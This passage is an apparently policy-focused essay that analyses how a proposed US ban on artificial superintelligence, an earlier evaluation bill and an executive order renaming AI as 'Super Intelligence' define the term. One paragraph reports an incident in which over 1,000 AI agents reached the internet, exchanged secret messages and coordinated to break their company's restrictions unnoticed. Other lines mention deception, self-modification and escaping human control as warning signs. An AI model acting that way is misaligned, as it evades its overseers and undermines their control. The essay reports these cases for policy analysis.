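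The most important word is "match", because AGI roughly means AI that matches people. This wording would ban AGI as defined by Genewein and colleagues, which equals the median person at most cognitive tasks, and AGI as defined in OpenAI's charter. The bill would therefore treat as superintelligence something that most researchers place a stage before it.

"Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of the median adult, which is a low standard, or of the best person at each task, which is a very high one. American courts generally resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the defendant, so a developer on trial would have a good argument for the higher standard. A court could also strike the definition down if it were too vague for people to know what it forbids. Neither rule ever applied to Bostrom's "much smarter", because it was not written as law.

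"A broad range" is narrower than "virtually all" and may be narrower than "most". A system that matches people at 40 out of 100 kinds of mental work seems to cover a broad range, although it is worse than people at the other 60. The words "or tasks" might lower the standard further, because a single field such as software contains hundreds of tasks.

The summary sets no margin and mentions neither creativity nor wisdom. A jury could count both as part of "human cognitive performance and capabilities", but a system with neither could still be illegal if it did well enough at other things.

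### Match, exceed or surpass

The summary may not reflect the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September. It closely resembles the announcement of 3 September but differs from later descriptions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the two had not yet released the full text at the time of the announcement.

| Source | Required performance | Range | Danger test |
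|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | "match or exceed" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Disempowerment of humanity |
| Announcement, 3 September | "surpass human intelligence" | None given | Overthrow of governments |
| Fortune, 23 September | Exceeds | None given | Destruction or disempowerment |
| Roll Call, 23 September | Exceeds | "across domains" | Destruction |
| Stan, 25 September | Beats | Most domains or tasks | Destruction or disempowerment |

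Sanders's Senate office announced the legislation in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The other accounts are Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report; Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026); and Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

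The sponsors probably revised the definition before they introduced the bill. "Destruction" is missing from the summary but appears in all three later accounts, and Stan, who links to the text of the bill, gives "most" in place of "a broad range". The change from "match" to "exceed" is weak evidence on its own, because the sponsors' announcement used "surpass" loosely and reporters might have done the same with "exceed".

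Changing the verb would help developers less than it seems, because anything that fully deserved the name AGI would probably exceed people at most tasks from the day it was finished. Replacing "a broad range" with "most" would help more, because a court could then count the tasks.

### A definition by danger

The danger test does not compare a system with human intelligence. A system could meet it despite being worse than people at poetry, law and friendship, and surpassing every scientist would not be enough to meet it. Intelligence still matters indirectly, because disempowering humanity would take a great deal of strategy, so a program that could only design a virus would not meet the test.

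Whether a system passes also depends on its surroundings. A model might be able to carry out such a plan with access to computer networks, money and laboratories, but not on an isolated computer. If governments greatly improved their defences, a system might stop being a superintelligence under this test without changing at all. That would be absurd in a definition of intellect, but it is sensible in a safety law, since lawmakers care about what a system could do to people.

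"Undermining the U.S. government" makes the test harder to apply. Overthrowing a government is fairly clear, but a system that produced persuasive lies before an election might also be said to undermine one. Because the phrase comes after "including by", it should cover only undermining that amounts to disempowering humanity, and it would be strange to describe a disinformation campaign that way. The summary also refers to "AI systems" in the danger test but to "an" AI system in the performance test. The plural may just be loose drafting, but if it is deliberate, a thousand cooperating agents could be illegal together even though each would be legal alone.

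The sponsors had a recent case of cooperating agents in mind. Sanders's announcement describes over 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This is good evidence that groups of agents can get out of control, but breaking into other companies' computers takes far less capability than disempowering humanity.

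The bill also deals with warning signs, but accounts of how it does so differ. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Stan, describing the bill's section-by-section summary, presents self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Language models can already deceive people, so a ban on every system with that ability would cover most chatbots, while a duty to watch for deception would not by itself ban anything.

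For the temporary pause, the sponsors used computing power as the test instead of judging intelligence. An "advanced" system is one whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, a total that 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach in just under twelve days. Developers can calculate the total before they start, so it is a much better trigger for a ban on development than a judgment of intelligence. But better training methods get more out of the same number of operations, which makes the total a worse guide to ability. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, slightly above the line.

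### The Risk Evaluation Act

Some of the bill's language appears to come from an earlier one. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Its definition of artificial superintelligence also covers AI that has the required abilities or that someone could easily modify to have them. But it requires three things together:

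- The AI can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that plausibly escape human control.

As in the Sanders summary, an AGI could satisfy "match" here, but it would not be a superintelligence under the 2025 bill if it could not modify itself. Hawley and Blumenthal joined ability and danger with "and", while Sanders and Casar used "or". If 30 systems matched people broadly and 10 were dangerous, with 8 in both groups, the "and" version would cover 8 systems and the "or" version 32.

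Oddly, the bill with the milder consequences has the narrower definition. The 2025 bill would require developers to give its evaluation programme information about their most advanced systems, including data, weights and architecture, before deploying them, but it would not send anyone to prison for building a superintelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable analysis from an institute that wants to stop superintelligence, praises the disclosure requirement and the bill's attention to loss of control and scheming. A vague definition is tolerable in an evaluation programme, because the worst result of including too much is some wasted testing, but in a ban it could put a company out of business.

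### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. The order applies the term to nearly everything the government had called AI, directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

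The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that an existing federal statute gives artificial intelligence. That statute, *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, describes a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, and so influence a real or virtual environment. It does not compare the system's abilities with a human's. A spam filter qualifies as a Super Intelligence under the order because it predicts whether a message is junk and moves it to another folder, and Deep Blue would qualify too.

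The White House's reasons apply to only a small part of what the order covers. In the passages Giella quotes, the White House argues that today's frontier systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" was new, and that they "amplify human ingenuity and unlock new forms of creativity". That may be true of frontier models, but the order also covers spam filters. The argument is also about helping people think, much like Licklider's, and does not show that the systems surpass anyone. Trump's own reasons were simpler. He said that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as Roll Call reported, and in December he called "super" much more accurate, although he added that it might sometimes be "too super". He has also described people who still use the old term as "the enemy".

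The order asked for a proper definition later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft one for Congress. The deadline was 28 November. No proposal appeared to have been published by 6 December, when Giella was still using the old statute to explain the term, though Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately. Wiley expected the proposal to build on a speech Kratsios had given to the UN Security Council about economic growth, scientific discovery and avoiding international rules that could hold back innovation. Those subjects would not determine how intelligent a system has to be to meet the definition.

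Critics mostly object that the word already had a meaning. In *'Super Intelligence'*, a Defense One explainer written a few days before the order, Croxton (2026) described the plan as rebranding AI with an existing term of art. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models that have reached or are close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Wiley raised the more practical concern that federal documents may stop matching the state laws, international standards and compliance programmes that companies also have to follow.

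Agencies have adopted the new term unevenly. In October the State Department told its staff to use it in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to change legal language or historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). Giella found that the department's page on Pax Silica, an agreement about the AI supply chain, calls it the flagship effort on Super Intelligence but then uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names, including a "Multi-agent AI Expert" for studying what lies underground.

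The bigger problem is that officials no longer have an obvious word for the stronger idea. Someone who reads that Congress may ban superintelligence, and that the government uses Super Intelligence to sort its mail, could reasonably conclude that the bill would ban mail-sorting software. Courts would probably be able to tell the two meanings apart, since each law can define its own terms.

### A frontier model and a person with an implant

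Two candidates for superintelligence show how much the bill and the order differ: a frontier model of late 2026, and a person whose brain implant has made her much more intelligent than anyone else. No existing implant can do this.

| Text | Frontier model | Person with an implant |
|---|---|---|
| Bill summary, performance test | Probably banned | Not covered |
| Performance test with "exceeds" and "most" | Depends on which humans count | Not covered |
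| Danger test | Probably not met | Not covered |
| Executive order | Super Intelligence | Not covered, but the implant's software is |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Not yet a superintelligence | A superintelligence, if she is far ahead in practically every field |

The model is plainly an AI system, and it matches typical people at programming, mathematics, translation, legal research and many other tasks, which is a broad range on any ordinary reading. A prosecutor could concede that the model learns poorly on the job, because the summary does not require it to match people at everything. If the law requires a system to exceed people at most tasks, the prosecutor would have to argue that "human" means the median person. A defence lawyer who persuaded the court that it means the best person at each task would probably win.

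The summary's wording would thus make it illegal to develop or deploy products that a great many people already use. The sponsors probably did not want this. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. The word "match" was a mistake if the sponsors meant to ban only systems more capable than today's.

The danger test is harder to apply to the model, because nobody can safely let it try to disempower humanity. Investigators would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, such as whether the model can break into a well-defended network. Current models could do serious damage, but to disempower humanity they would have to keep control while people tried to take it back. No incident so far comes close to showing that they could.

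Neither text covers the person with the implant, because both concern only artificial systems. Under the bill, she would not be a superintelligence even if she surpassed every human at every mental task or planned to overthrow the government. Chalmers would classify her differently, because he counts people with implants as artificial. The federal definition of AI mentions "human-based inputs", but that makes her at most a source of data for her implant.

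Even a modest implant contains software that predicts what the woman is trying to say from the activity of her neurons, and this software fits the federal definition of AI. Under the executive order, the decoder is therefore Super Intelligence, but the woman using it is not. The bill would not cover a simple decoder, which has only one skill. But Bostrom expected that an implant able to make someone vastly more intelligent would have to do much of the thinking itself, and such a device might match people across a broad range of tasks on its own. The company that made it would then have broken the law, and the new department, which would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, would have to decide what to do about one implanted in a person.
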